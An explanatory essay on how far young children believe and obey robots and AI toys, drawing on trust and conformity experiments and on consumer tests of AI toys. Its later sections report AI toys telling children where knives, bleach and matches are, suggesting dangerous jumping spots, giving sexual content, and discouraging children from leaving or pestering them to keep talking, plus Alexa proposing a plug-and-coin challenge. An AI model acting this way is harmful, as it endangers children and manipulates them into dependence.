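### What it takes to lose a child's trust

In most of these experiments a speaker is always right or always wrong. Flanagan and colleagues tested what happens when an accurate partner starts giving wrong answers. They had 168 American children aged four to seven play a word-guessing game over Zoom with a video of either Nao or a woman. In each of eight rounds the child saw an unfamiliar object and three possible names. The partner guessed a name, and then the child chose one. A bell or a buzzer followed, and the experimenter said who had been correct.

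In the first round, when the children knew nothing about their partner, about 61% followed its suggestion, whether the partner was a robot or a human. The rate expected from guessing was 33%. The partner was right in the first four rounds, and the children's trust rose. The partner was wrong in every round after that.

After one wrong answer, between 57% and 68% of the children in each group still followed their partner, even though a buzzer and an adult had pointed out the mistake. Most lost confidence after a second wrong answer, when between 25% and 43% still followed in all the groups but one. In the remaining group, the partner was a woman who pointed and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one", and only 7% followed her.

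Six- and seven-year-olds were less trusting than the younger children throughout, and an unexplained mistake by the robot reduced their trust more. But when the robot apologised, they went on trusting it longer than they trusted a woman who gave the same apology. A toy can apologise without becoming more accurate, so this kind of trust may be undeserved.

### Measuring calibration

A child who believes a device 90% of the time may be well or badly calibrated. It depends on which 90% she believes. One way to measure calibration is to compare how often a child accepts what is true with how often she accepts what is false:

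calibration gap = (share of correct statements accepted) − (share of incorrect statements accepted)

A child who accepts every true statement and no false ones has a gap of 100 percentage points. A gap of zero means she accepts false statements as often as true ones, and a negative gap means she accepts false ones more often.

Suppose a toy makes 40 factual statements to a child in a day and gets 2 wrong. The table compares four imaginary children (all the numbers are invented).

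| Child | True statements accepted, of 38 | False statements accepted, of 2 | Calibration gap | Correct judgements, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 38 | 2 | 0 points | 38 |
| Accepts 90% of everything | 34.2 | 1.8 | 0 points | 34.4 |
| Accepts half of everything | 19 | 1 | 0 points | 20 |
| Accepts 90% of what is true and 30% of what is false | 34.2 | 0.6 | 60 points | 35.6 |

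The last column counts a judgement as correct if the child accepts a true statement or rejects a false one. The child who believes everything scores best because the toy is usually right. She even beats the fourth child, the only one with any ability to tell the toy's mistakes from its true statements. If all mistakes were equally harmful, believing everything would be a sensible policy with this toy. The gap matters because some mistakes are more harmful than others, and one of the toy's two mistakes might be about whether a berry is safe to eat.

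The second child accepts about 54 false statements in a month. She can learn only from the mistakes she discovers, for example when her brother laughs or when something the toy told her turns out not to work. In five days the toy makes 200 statements, of which 10 are false. If she discovers one mistake in ten, she finds out about only one of these, so the toy seems to her to be right 99.5% of the time when it is actually right 95% of the time.

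In Flanagan's game, trust dropped sharply after two wrong answers in a row. At the rate this girl notices mistakes, the chance that she will catch mistakes in any two successive statements is 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000. With 40 statements a day, that would happen about once in 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Real errors probably come in clusters, so she might not have to wait as long, but her experience of the toy is still very different from the game's eight rounds with a buzzer.

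Even if the child becomes suspicious, it may not help her much. Suppose she starts accepting 70% of everything the toy says instead of 90%. She now avoids 0.4 false statements a day, but she also rejects 7.6 true ones she used to accept, and she is still as likely to accept a false statement as a true one. To do better, she needs some way to tell which statements are wrong, such as knowledge of the subject or a toy that sounds unsure when its answer is more likely to be wrong.

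### Why obvious mistakes can be useful

*Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) reports an experiment on how children react to unreliable information. Sixty children heard ten statements about animals from an electronic book and judged whether each was true. For half of the children all ten were true, and for the others some were false. The first group averaged 9.4 correct judgements out of ten and the second averaged 8.4, so children can have a large calibration gap when the topic is familiar.

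All the children then heard a claim that zorpies, aliens who wear glasses, each have exactly three eyes. They could look under the glasses of up to 20 zorpies, one at a time, before deciding whether to believe it. Those who had heard only true statements checked 2.2 zorpies on average, and those who had heard some false ones checked 6.6. Some children in the second group checked all 20, but the difference remained when the researchers capped the count at eight.

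The claim was true, so the extra checking didn't change the answer. It would have mattered if, say, two of the 20 zorpies had only two eyes. A child who checks two at random has about a 20% chance of finding at least one of them, compared with about 59% for a child who checks seven.

In a second experiment, 62 children heard statements in different voices, as if from a search engine. The share of false statements ranged from none to 80%. Children who had heard more false statements checked more zorpies, and this effect was stronger in older children, especially the seven-year-olds. Children seem to notice how reliable their surroundings are and adjust how much they check.

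So a child should learn little caution from a mostly accurate toy. If it is right about lions and buses and wrong only about things she has never heard of, it will seem to her like the book with no mistakes. Orticio and colleagues similarly conclude that carefully filtered children's media may dampen scepticism by leaving children no errors to catch. This is a weak reason to make toys less accurate. Halving a toy's errors would halve the false things a trusting child accepts, whereas nobody knows how long the wariness from a ten-minute experiment lasts. Occasional mistakes that a child can easily catch, perhaps as part of a game, might teach the same wariness with less risk.

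The experiment also made checking unusually easy, because the evidence was on the screen and each look gave a clear answer. A child who wants to check what her toy told her about a mushroom generally has to find an adult.

### Do children overtrust generative AI?

The robots in the classic experiments mostly followed scripts, and Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018. No published experiment appears to have used the selective trust procedure to test children aged three to six with a toy that runs on a large language model. The evidence on generative AI comes mainly from older children, and researchers have used "trust" to describe several different measures.

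Children who know a lot about *Pokémon* or *Star Wars* readily spot ChatGPT's mistakes about them, but children are more likely to overtrust AI on subjects they don't know, according to earlier research reviewed in *AI just keeps guessing* (2025). The same child could therefore have a large calibration gap on one topic and none on another. Parents who hear their son correct his toy about Pikachu might wrongly conclude that he would also catch a mistake about medicine. ChatGPT and similar systems give users no built-in sign of which answers are sound.

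In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported overtrust of ChatGPT among 26 middle-school girls. The group was small, and all the girls were older than the children who are the main market for talking toys.

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots. The learners could set how confident a chatbot sounded, from "I'm not sure, but..." to a flat statement of the answer. Those aged 10 to 13 chose significantly more confidence than those aged 14 to 18. Some of the younger students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do.

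Surveys about trust can mislead, because a ten-year-old who says that she trusts a chatbot may mean that it behaves as expected, much as people trust an alarm clock. She may not believe what it says. Tests that record which statements a child accepts avoid this problem. Ozturk and colleagues cite one finding of that kind, in which learners adopted a chatbot's wrong answers less often when it expressed uncertainty. That would help a child only if the toy sounded unsure mainly when it was wrong, since hedging every answer equally would not help her tell which ones were mistaken.

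In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) tested a different ability. They showed 37 children aged six to ten short texts and pictures and asked whether each came from a human teacher or a "SmartBot". The children were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, and adults were right 59% of the time. Children who used more technology at home did worse. This counts against the idea that growing up with devices teaches children to recognise AI-generated content, although the study was small and such a link can have many causes.

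The children judged who had made something, and a machine can write a true text, so this result doesn't show that they believed false statements. A child holding a talking dinosaur knows where the voice is coming from. The result matters more for stories and pictures that reach her without an obvious speaker, because she can't be stricter with a machine if she doesn't know she is dealing with one.

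There is decent evidence that children overtrust generative AI on unfamiliar subjects, but there is little for children under eight. The problem is probably worse at four than at twelve, because much more is unfamiliar to a four-year-old. Li and Yow found that children are strict towards machines that make mistakes, which could reduce overtrust, but only when the child notices the mistake.

### From the name of a thing to advice about danger

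A child risks nothing by believing that a turkey baster is called a "mido". She has no earlier opinion about the name, and nobody has told her otherwise. Safety advice differs in all these ways. When a toy says that a pan has cooled down, the child may remember her father's rule about the cooker, she may want what is in the pan, and she can get burned if the toy is wrong.

Researchers have tested this with human informants. In *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger*, a field study of 240 children aged three to six, an adult the children didn't know told each child things the child knew to be either true or false, then tried to lead the child to another place on the school grounds. When the stranger was a woman, children were less willing to leave with her if what she had told them was false.

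Selective trust thus carries over from trivial facts to a decision that matters for safety. A stranger became more persuasive by being right about things unrelated to whether it was safe to go with her. A toy that is right about lions and buses all day may gain a child's trust in the same way, and the child could then rely on its advice about a pan.

Older children consider the subject when deciding which robot to trust. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed six- to nine-year-olds identical-looking robots and described one as able to think and remember and another as able to feel love and know what is nice or mean. The children trusted the thinking robot more on factual questions, but not in a social situation. These differences emerged between the ages of seven and eight. A younger child may be less able to understand that a toy can be a good friend without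 being a reliable source on electricity.

Health is the closest topic to safety in this research. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. The children chose a doctor over a chatbot in 98% of choices, but a grown-up over a chatbot in only 60%. Choosing whom to ask is easier than doubting a toy that has already answered, and most of these children were older than those likely to sleep with a talking bear.

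No published study appears to have had a device give young children false safety advice and measured how many believed it. The experiments with object names can't supply that number, and an estimate based on them could be too high or too low. Children might be more careful when they could get hurt. But they also know less about gas, medicines and electricity than about cars and cups, so they may have no way to tell when a toy's safety advice is wrong.

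The direction of the error matters here too. A child who wrongly believes that a hot pan is cold burns her hand, while the opposite mistake only keeps her from touching a harmless pan. A single calibration gap would hide this difference, so researchers would need to measure one gap for warnings and another for reassurances. They could do so safely with made-up hazards. For example, a toy might tell a child which of several harmless boxes will buzz loudly when she opens them and which will stay quiet, and be wrong about a few of each. A child who believed every warning but checked the reassurances would score poorly on the warnings, but the same habit would protect her fairly well in a kitchen.

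## When does a child do what a device tells them?

A boy who has caught his toy dinosaur getting three animals wrong may still put his shoes on when it tells him to. Researchers can't tell whether children obey devices just from knowing what they believe, so they have to watch what children do.

Researchers have studied both compliance, which means doing what one is told, and conformity, which means changing an answer or action to match what others say or do, without being told to. A boy complies if he puts his shoes on when his companion dinosaur tells him to. If the dinosaur says "I think the red one is bigger" and he switches his answer to red, he has conformed, whether or not he privately agrees.

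### Three robots and an eye test

The standard test of conformity comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked college students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Several people secretly working for Asch answered first, and on most rounds they all named the same wrong line. On those rounds, the students went along with them about a third of the time, although the right answer was obvious.

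In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues replaced the human helpers in Asch's line-judging experiment with three Nao robots, each 58 centimetres tall. Forty-three pupils aged seven to nine at a primary school in the Plymouth area of England took what the experimenter called an "eye test". Twenty-one took it alone, and 22 took it with the robots, which answered before them. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the robots all named the same wrong line. Occasionally a robot turned to look at the child after answering.

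Children who worked alone were right 87% of the time and those who sat with robots 75%, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*. In the 12 rounds in which the robots were wrong, 74% of the second group's mistakes matched the robots'. In the six rounds in which the robots were right, the second group did no worse than the children who worked alone, so the robots were not simply distracting them.

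The 74% is the share of the children's mistakes that matched the robots' answers. Bower, reporting the experiment for Science News, mistakenly described it as the share of the robots' wrong answers that the children agreed with. Over 12 rounds, a child with the robots made about three mistakes, and about 2.2 of them matched the robots. A child working alone made about 1.6 mistakes. With two wrong lines to choose from, about half of those, or 0.8, would have matched the robots' answers by chance. So the robots changed roughly 1.4 answers in 12. That is a real effect on a task these children could do, but they still contradicted the three robots most of the time.

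Adults contradicted the robots even more. Vollmer and colleagues gave 60 adults the same test, either alone, with three people or with the three robots. The people led them into mistakes, but the robots had no measurable effect. The adults later said they had assumed the robots were malfunctioning or not advanced enough, Smithsonian magazine reported. Tony Belpaeme, a roboticist on the team, thought the robots were "too small, too toylike" to influence adults. His explanation is not very reassuring about children, whose talking toys are designed to be small and toylike.

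It is unclear whether the children believed the robots. Vollmer and colleagues interpret the result as social pressure, because the right line was easy to see. But children working alone still got 13% of their answers wrong, so some of those tested with the robots may have been unsure and taken the robots' answers as a hint. Asch found that people who wrote their answers down in private tended to resist the group. Private answers could therefore help distinguish pressure from persuasion, but the children in Plymouth only answered aloud. The experiment also can't show whether robots influence a child more or less than classmates do, because no child was tested with a group of three other children. It is hard to get schoolchildren to act convincingly as secret helpers.

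A child at home also usually has one talking toy, rather than three that agree. In Asch's experiments, conformity dropped sharply when just one member of the group gave a different answer. A brother who contradicts it might similarly make a child less likely to go along with a toy, if he is in the room.

### A doll that says it's OK

In *My Doll Says It's OK*, Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) tested 40 children aged four to ten using My Friend Cayla, a doll that looks and sounds like a toddler. A researcher secretly controlled what the doll said. Twelve children had the doll as a partner, 14 had an adult and 14 had no partner.

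In the first test, each child answered questions on a tablet about whether five things were "OK or not OK". Two questions were moral, about teasing and hitting another child, and three were about conventions, such as taking out a toy during snack time. The child then played noughts and crosses with the partner and answered the same questions again, but this time the partner answered first and said everything was OK. The partner never argued if the child disagreed.

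The adult influenced many of the children's answers, mostly about conventions. The doll had less influence overall, and Williams and colleagues found a significant difference between its group and the children who had no partner on the moral questions but not on the conventions. This surprised them, because children usually give way more easily on conventions. They suggest that some children were testing the doll. One child, whom they call Jamie, stared at the doll, Cayla, after it approved of teasing and chose "Not OK", then looked at it again on the next question and chose "OK" from then on.

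The moral result may also be due to chance. The team made six comparisons with small groups, and making more comparisons increases the likelihood that at least one will look significant when there is no real effect. A common correction for six comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.008. The doll's p-values were 0.048 overall and 0.033 for the moral questions. Only the adult's overall effect, at 0.004, would meet the corrected threshold.

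Thirty-one of the children took the second test, which was about breaking a rule. A researcher gave the child a box with a treat in it, asked the child to wait and not look inside, and left the room for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the partner encouraged the child to look, first by remarking that there was a surprise in the box and finally by saying, "Look inside the box and let's see the treat."

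| Partner in the room | Children | Average wait before opening the box |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11 | 4 min 53 s |
| Adult | 12 | 3 min 51 s |
| Doll | 8 | 4 min 58 s |

Eight children opened the box early, and six of them were with the adult. Children with the doll waited as long as children with no partner. Several children told the doll off. Although the doll couldn't move, a boy called Casey in the paper said, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty," and moved the box out of its reach.

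Eight children are too few to show that dolls can't persuade children to break rules. The comparison with the adult is also uneven because the doll sounds like a toddler. Williams and colleagues would have preferred to use a child instead of the adult, but thought it unethical to train one for the role. They expect a device to have more influence if it looks or sounds like an adult, or if the child has known it for longer.

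The doll's instruction also contradicted an adult's, because a researcher had just told the children not to open the box. In the invented example of the bear and the smoke alarm, nobody had told the girl to leave her room, so the bear's command didn't conflict with anyone else's. The box test suggests that children will often follow a clear instruction from an adult over a toy's, but it doesn't show how often they obey a toy when they have no other instruction.

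What the children said about the doll Cayla did not predict what they did. In the paper, a boy called Avery never changed an answer to agree with the doll and often scolded it, yet he said afterwards that it always told the truth, explaining, "She is a very nice doll."

### Hints, requests and wrong sums

Children go along more readily when a device makes suggestions and no adult has said otherwise. In *Nudges with conversational agents and social robots*, Mehenni and colleagues (2020) studied indirect suggestions meant to sway a decision. Ninety-one French-speaking children aged five to ten talked with an adapted Google Home speaker, a Pepper robot or a person during a game. In the first results, both machines influenced the children's choices more than the person did. This is the opposite of the result with the box, where the adult was the persuasive one. Perhaps a hint is harder to resist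 than an order because the child may not notice there is anything to refuse.

Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme found in *Children Comply with a Robot's Indirect Requests* that children generally did what a robot indirectly asked of them during teaching, and that the robot's form made no significant difference. Its behaviour may matter more. *Impact of robot responsiveness and adult involvement on children's social behaviours* (2016) found that children did more exercise with a robot that responded to them. The paper's explanation is that children apply the usual rules about following instructions to a robot they see as a social being, but may not feel obliged to obey one they see as a machine. When speech recognition failed and the robot talked nonsense, children on their own with it typically looked towards the experimenter, but a child using a device in a bedroom may have nobody to look to.

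A robot's past conduct can also affect whether children go along with it. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) had 116 children aged eight to ten watch a robot either share Lego bricks with another child or keep them. Each child then decided whether to risk bricks on cooperating with the same robot. Of those who had seen it share, 81% took the risk, compared with 36% of those who had seen it keep the bricks. Nobody gave the children an order, so the study measured cooperation rather than obedience, but it suggests that children may be more willing to do what a toy asks if it has been kind to their friends.

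In *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!*, Calvo-Barajas, Elgarf and colleagues (2021) tested whether fear or the promise of a reward would better persuade children to follow a robot's suggestions. At two schools in Lisbon, 69 children aged seven to nine each pretended to be locked in a spaceship with a robot head called EMYS and had to find the key by pressing buttons on a screen. In one version the ship was about to explode and the robot acted scared, while in the other there was a present to win and it acted excited. In both versions the robot suggested which button to press, and some of its suggestions were wrong. The children mostly followed them, and there was no significant difference between fear and reward.

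Children's answers about trusting the robot's advice did not seem to reliably predict whether they took it. Children who called the robot, EMYS, helpful followed its suggestions less often, but this is weak evidence about trust because the question was whether EMYS had helped the child "create a better story", which was a different part of the session. The team also checked 35 such correlations, and one or two of those would probably look significant by chance.

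*Robot Tutors or Peers?* (Rutatola, Ntahomvukye and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of a robot powered by a language model. It involved 54 older children, with an average age of 12.7, at two Tanzanian primary schools. Two Nao robots, using GPT-4 for most of their conversation, helped the pupils with hard exam problems. The robots also asked four very easy sums and disputed whatever answer the pupil gave. If a pupil said that 8 + 2 is 10, the robot argued for 16, "because if we have two eights, we add them together".

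In a written test beforehand, 51 of the 54 pupils solved all four sums in a similar set. Yet 13 pupils (24%) gave up at least one right answer for the robot's wrong one, and three of them did so on all four sums. Overall, pupils switched from a right answer to the robot's wrong one in 26 of 216 cases (12%). Most pupils kept their right answers, and many said later that they had thought the robot's wrong answers were a test of their understanding.

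The pupils who had given in told the interviewers that they suppressed their doubts because the robot had been right about the hard problems. One reasoned that the robot praised right answers and corrected wrong ones, so an answer it corrected must be wrong. That was a sensible inference from what the robot had done until then. It also shows why researchers find it hard to separate belief from compliance, because a pupil can know that 8 + 2 is 10 and still wonder whether the robot knows something more.

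One robot introduced itself as a teacher and the other as a fellow learner. Rutatola and colleagues conclude that the learner was more persuasive, because a larger share of the changes it caused were from right to wrong. But the learner caused 14 such changes and the teacher 12, which is hardly a difference. Most pupils with the fellow learner thought it was a teacher because it knew so much.

Adults seem to care more about a robot's title, although the results conflict. *A Matter of Height* (2025) describes an experiment by Saunderson and Nejat in which people were more willing to follow a robot presented as a peer than one presented as an authority. Saunderson argues in Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* that an authority has to seem legitimate before people will follow it. But people will also obey an illegitimate authority. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*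 (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) showed that a robot running an experiment could press adults to continue a very tedious task. They protested significantly more to the robot than others did to a human, according to *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025).

### Which orders children think they should obey

Developmental psychologists were asking children about legitimate authority long before talking toys existed. They usually tell a child a short story in which someone gives another child an order, then ask whether it was all right to give the order and whether the child in the story should obey.

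William Damon interviewed children in the 1970s and found that their reasons for obeying change with age. The youngest, at about four, tend to confuse what a parent orders with what they themselves want. Somewhat older children point to the parent's size or power to punish. By about eight or nine, they are more likely to mention that the parent knows more or has looked after them. But even young children told Damon it would be wrong to obey a parent who ordered a child to steal or hurt someone.

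Elliot Turiel argued that children sort rules into kinds. They think hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, because it hurts, but standing up during story time is wrong only because of a rule, so a teacher can allow it. They also come to see some matters, such as whom to play with, as personal. Between the ages of four and five, children become less willing to accept orders about these matters or orders to do something odd.

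Turiel's distinction could also explain why Cayla apparently had little influence on the children's judgments about conventions. Only someone in charge of a nursery can suspend its rule about toys at snack time, and the children may have reasoned that a doll that sounds like a toddler has no such authority. The same theory makes the doll's effect on the moral questions harder to explain, which is another reason for a larger study.

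Marta Laupa and Turiel also studied who children think may give orders. In work published in 1986, they asked schoolchildren about commands from adults and from other children, some of whom had an official position at the school. Being an adult was not enough to give someone authority, and children often gave more weight to a pupil whom the school had put in charge than to an adult with no position there. Laupa later found that knowledge counts too. Setting also matters, since children see a head teacher's authority as belonging mainly to the school and don't automatically extend it to a park.

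A talking bear does poorly by most of these standards. It isn't an adult and has no position unless somebody gives it one, though it does seem to know a lot. In *Who's the Boss?*, Pu, Rogers and colleagues (2026) asked 17 children aged six to nine, in a 75-minute design session, when a robot should take control, share it or give way. The children saw robots as less legitimate authorities than humans. They resisted robot control most in matters adults usually regulate and in matters tied to their own skills or self-expression, and were more open to it where they felt less competent. They also accepted a robot teacher acting more independently than a robot classmate, and expected a robot they were mentoring to defer to them.

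The children in that session were also more open to robots that could take over from a controlling adult. This might be because a robot's orders seem easier to ignore. If so, children would welcome a robot that announces bedtime largely because they could ignore it and stay up. This is only a possibility, since there were just 17 children and they had no actual orders to obey.

All this suggests that a child of five or so would object if a toy told her to hit her brother. But she can object only to harm she recognizes. "Stay here and shut the door" breaks no moral rule, concerns safety, and sounds like something a sensible adult would say. Whether it is dangerous depends on facts about smoke and batteries that she doesn't know. The psychologists' stories mostly involve harm that is obvious to a child, such as fighting or stealing, so we can learn little from them about how children respond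 to a harmful order that sounds like good advice.

The interviews also measure what children think a story character should do. A girl can sincerely say that nobody has to obey a toy, then do what the toy says because no one else is talking to her.

### Does the toy borrow a parent's authority?

Children accept orders from a pupil whom a school has put in charge, so they might also accept them from a toy that a parent has put in charge. A father who says "When Bear says it's bedtime, it's bedtime" has put the bear in charge of bedtime. Vollmer and colleagues similarly suggest that the children in their study may have been deferring partly to the experimenter, who introduced the robots by name and made eye contact with each one while explaining the task. They point out that most robots will have an owner, which could make a robot a proxy for its owner's influence.

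Giving a child a toy gives the toy much less authority than putting it in charge does. Parents also give children drums and water pistols, and children don't treat these as authorities. Similarly, in the test with the box, a researcher introduced Cayla to the children, but this did not persuade them to follow the doll against the researcher's own instruction. Even if an adult's introduction gives a toy some authority, children probably won't obey the toy over that adult.

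Cases are harder when the adult has said nothing on the subject, or when the toy claims to speak for the adult ("Mummy says turn off the light"). A child could believe the claim simply because a parent bought the toy, set it up and left it in the room. The claim might also be true, if the parent typed that rule into the app.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether children obey a toy more when a parent has put it in charge, although it would be fairly easy to do. Parents could tell half the children "Bear is in charge of tidying up" and the other half "Here's Bear to play with". The bear would then ask every child to put some blocks in a box while the parent was out of the room. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second obeyed, researchers would need about 95 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Earlier studies were smaller. Williams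 and colleagues had eight children with the doll in the box test, and Vollmer and colleagues had 22 with the robots.

### Orders nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have had a device give young children a dangerous command and recorded how many obeyed. The existing tests use lines on a screen, a treat in a box, buttons in a pretend spaceship and easy sums. There also seems to be no good test of a device that forbids a child to do something risky, although that is a large part of guarding. In the nearest evidence, *Robots to the Rescue* (Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025) reports that discouragement from a robot reduced risk-taking among young adults, but this may not apply to a three-year-old who wants to climb a bookcase.

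Almost all the experiments also took place in a single session, usually at school or in a laboratory, with a robot or doll the child had just met. A child who has had the same toy for a year might obey it more readily, or less readily if she has learned that nothing happens when she disobeys.

Nobody has run the most informative test of whether children obey devices, for good ethical reasons. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ordered adults to give a stranger what they thought were painful electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but many people obeyed, and some were badly distressed by what they were doing. The experiments became a standard example of what ethics committees now try to prevent. Cormier and colleagues used boredom instead of pain, and they still devoted part of their paper to the ethics of having robots pressure people.

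Children in these experiments need more protection than adults. A parent can consent for a four-year-old, but the child may not realise that she is free to stop, particularly when the experiment tests whether she obeys. The researchers also have to undo the deception afterwards. Vollmer and colleagues told the children that the robots had been trying to "trick" them, which most eight-year-olds can understand. Rutatola and colleagues chose sums easy enough for the mistakes to be obvious, had teachers supervise every session, and told the pupils about the deception straight away. A much younger child might remember the order and forget the correction. An experiment that told her to touch a cooker, even a cold one, would also give her practice at touching it.

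Researchers could stop a child as soon as she set off to obey, before she reached anything that looked dangerous, but the result would still be hard to interpret. Children in an experiment have reason to think that the adults running it won't let them get hurt, so it may be reasonable for them to obey a frightening order. A high rate of obedience therefore wouldn't prove that children would do the same at home. But a child at home may reason in much the same way, thinking that her parents wouldn't have given her a bear that tells her to do dangerous things.

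## What do devices on sale actually tell children?

That reasoning is safe only if shops don't sell such bears. PIRG's annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland*, used to be mostly about choking hazards and lead. AI toys first appeared in it in 2025, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). PIRG's researchers tested seven AI toys for the edition of 17 November 2026.

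The GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, the two that gave sexually explicit answers, also told the researchers where to find dangerous household items, Daily Voice reported. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, gave directions to bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. After listing places where a family might keep the bags, it told the user to go and look, saying, "Let's try checking those spots."

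These answers are not equally bad. Most five-year-olds already know where the knives are, but few know how to light a match.

FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma did much better in 2026, when it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The year before, it would talk about sex at length and tell users where to find knives and matches, and FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys for a time. PIRG also criticised Alilo's bunny in a follow-up test in December 2025, and the company said it was "conducting a rigorous and detailed review". The bunny failed again in 2026, and PIRG called Alilo's response "insufficient".

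Kumma's improvement suggests that a maker can fix much of this if it tries. But the result applies only to the software the bear was using that month. A toy's model usually runs on a remote server, so the maker can change what the toy says overnight, for better or worse, without changing how it looks.

### The 2025 tests, and toys that didn't want to say goodbye

For the first round of tests in PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys: Kumma, Curio's rocket Grok, Miko 3 and a small robot, Robot MINI. Robot MINI could not stay online long enough to test, according to the blog Data Privacy and Security Insider. The researchers looked at how the other three handled sensitive topics and privacy, whether they encouraged long use, and what controls they gave parents.

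All three toys told the researchers where to find potentially dangerous objects, according to PIRG, quoted in TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears*. PIRG tested a different set of toys in 2026, and both sets were small, so the drop from three out of three to two out of seven doesn't show that the toys have improved. Campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site alone, so a test of seven can't show what share of the market would fail.

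In 2025, researchers found that one toy, already in a conversation about sex, brought up new sexual topics without being asked. Two of the toys sometimes discouraged the researchers from leaving when they said they had to go.

### What the 27% covers

Researchers at Common Sense Media assessed the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 in a January 2026 report, speaking to them through child accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They asked prepared questions and also played freely with the toys. They judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children.

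That figure covers content about self-harm, drugs and other mature subjects, along with risky advice, unsafe role play and poor personal boundaries. In one fairly mild case, Bondu correctly explained a piece of cannabis slang to a tester whose account gave an age of six. In a more dangerous case, a tester posing as an eight-year-old told Miko 3 about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot suggested several places, including some high enough for a fatal fall, and added a reminder to be safe.

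Common Sense Media does not say how many outputs it rated, how the 27% divides among the three toys, or how much of it came from free play. It concludes that the actual rate is "much higher" than parents report, since only 4% of parents knew of their child's toy having said something inappropriate. But the 27% is a share of replies, not of parents. If 27% of replies in ordinary play were unsuitable, only about one ten-reply conversation in 23 would be free of them (0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.043), and almost any parent who listened for a few minutes would hear one. Parents surely miss many unsuitable replies, but probably not that many. Prepared questions are useful for finding weak spots, but they probably raised the figure, which makes it much less useful for estimating what a child hears in ordinary play.

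The assessment also describes features that encourage a child to bond with the toy. The toys remember earlier conversations, use the child's name often, and respond with what sounds like concern or excitement about the child's day. When a tester expressed worry about using Bondu too much, it insisted that it was "real as your friend". Miko 3 agreed to talk all night. When a tester with a six-year-old's account stopped answering, Bondu sent several messages to restart the conversation. The researchers found no guardrails against attachment or dependence in any of the three toys.

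Common Sense Media argues that makers design these features deliberately, because families have a reason to keep paying for a toy their child loves. Some companion toys limit free use to 30 hours a month, and some steer children towards videos that cost extra. This gives makers a motive, though it doesn't prove what they intended in each case. A good tutor would also remember a child's name and what she was working on last week, but it is harder to think of an educational reason for pestering a six-year-old who has gone quiet.

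### A plug and a coin

The best-known dangerous command to a child came from a smart speaker. In December 2021, a ten-year-old American girl who had been doing physical exercises from online videos asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge. Alexa suggested one involving a plug and a coin, which could have caused a severe electric shock or a fire. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, was there and shouted "No, Alexa, no!" Livdahl later wrote on Twitter that her daughter was too smart to have done it anyway. Amazon called the answer an error and said it had acted quickly to fix it.

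Alexa had searched the web and read out part of an article warning people about the challenge. The extract included the instructions but not the warning. No large language model was involved. A current one would probably detect the danger more often than that search did, but it can also make up bad advice.

This case is more worrying than most of the toy tests because the girl only asked for something to do. It would be silly to teach a child not to make such a harmless request, though a parent can teach her not to ask about knives.

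A BBC reporter also got an unexpected reply in November 2026 from My Baby Bunny, a plush toy that British websites sell for children aged three and up. She asked it how babies are made, and then what "sexual" meant. The toy apparently misheard and replied as if she had said she wanted to die, according to *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026). It advised her to call the emergency services and get away from anything dangerous, then apologised when she explained that she hadn't said that.

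That is sound advice for somebody in danger, but the toy gave it to somebody who wasn't. An adult can work out that the toy has made a mistake, but a four-year-old might be frightened or ring for an ambulance. The BBC could not find out who makes the bunny, so nobody could explain the reply. The reporter also tried Grem, which referred sensitive questions, such as how to run away from home, to adults. Its maker, Curio, told the BBC that child safety guides its product development.

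### Who raised the subject?

These cases differ in how much the person did to bring about the reply.

| Device and tester | What the person did | What the device did |
|---|---|---|
| Alilo bunny (PIRG, 2026) | Asked about plastic bags | Listed places to look and proposed checking them |
| Miko 3 (Common Sense Media) | Talked about jumping from high places and asked for more | Suggested dangerous places |
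| Alexa (a family at home, 2021) | Asked for a challenge | Proposed one that could cause an electric shock |
| My Baby Bunny (BBC, 2026) | Asked what a word meant | Told her to call emergency services |
| Two toys (PIRG, 2025) | Said they had to go | Discouraged them from leaving |
| Bondu (Common Sense Media) | Stopped answering | Sent several messages to restart the conversation |

Leading questions are a fair test, since small children do ask where things are, and some like jumping off furniture. But giving a bad answer to such a question is different from telling a child, unprompted, to climb out of a window.

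The published accounts of these tests appear to include no case in which a companion toy gave a dangerous command that nothing in the conversation had led up to. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports a case that comes close, in which a toy repeated a request for a child to jump off a balcony, but the request came from the tester. This repetition would still matter in a home where an older brother might get the toy to repeat such a request to a younger child as a prank.

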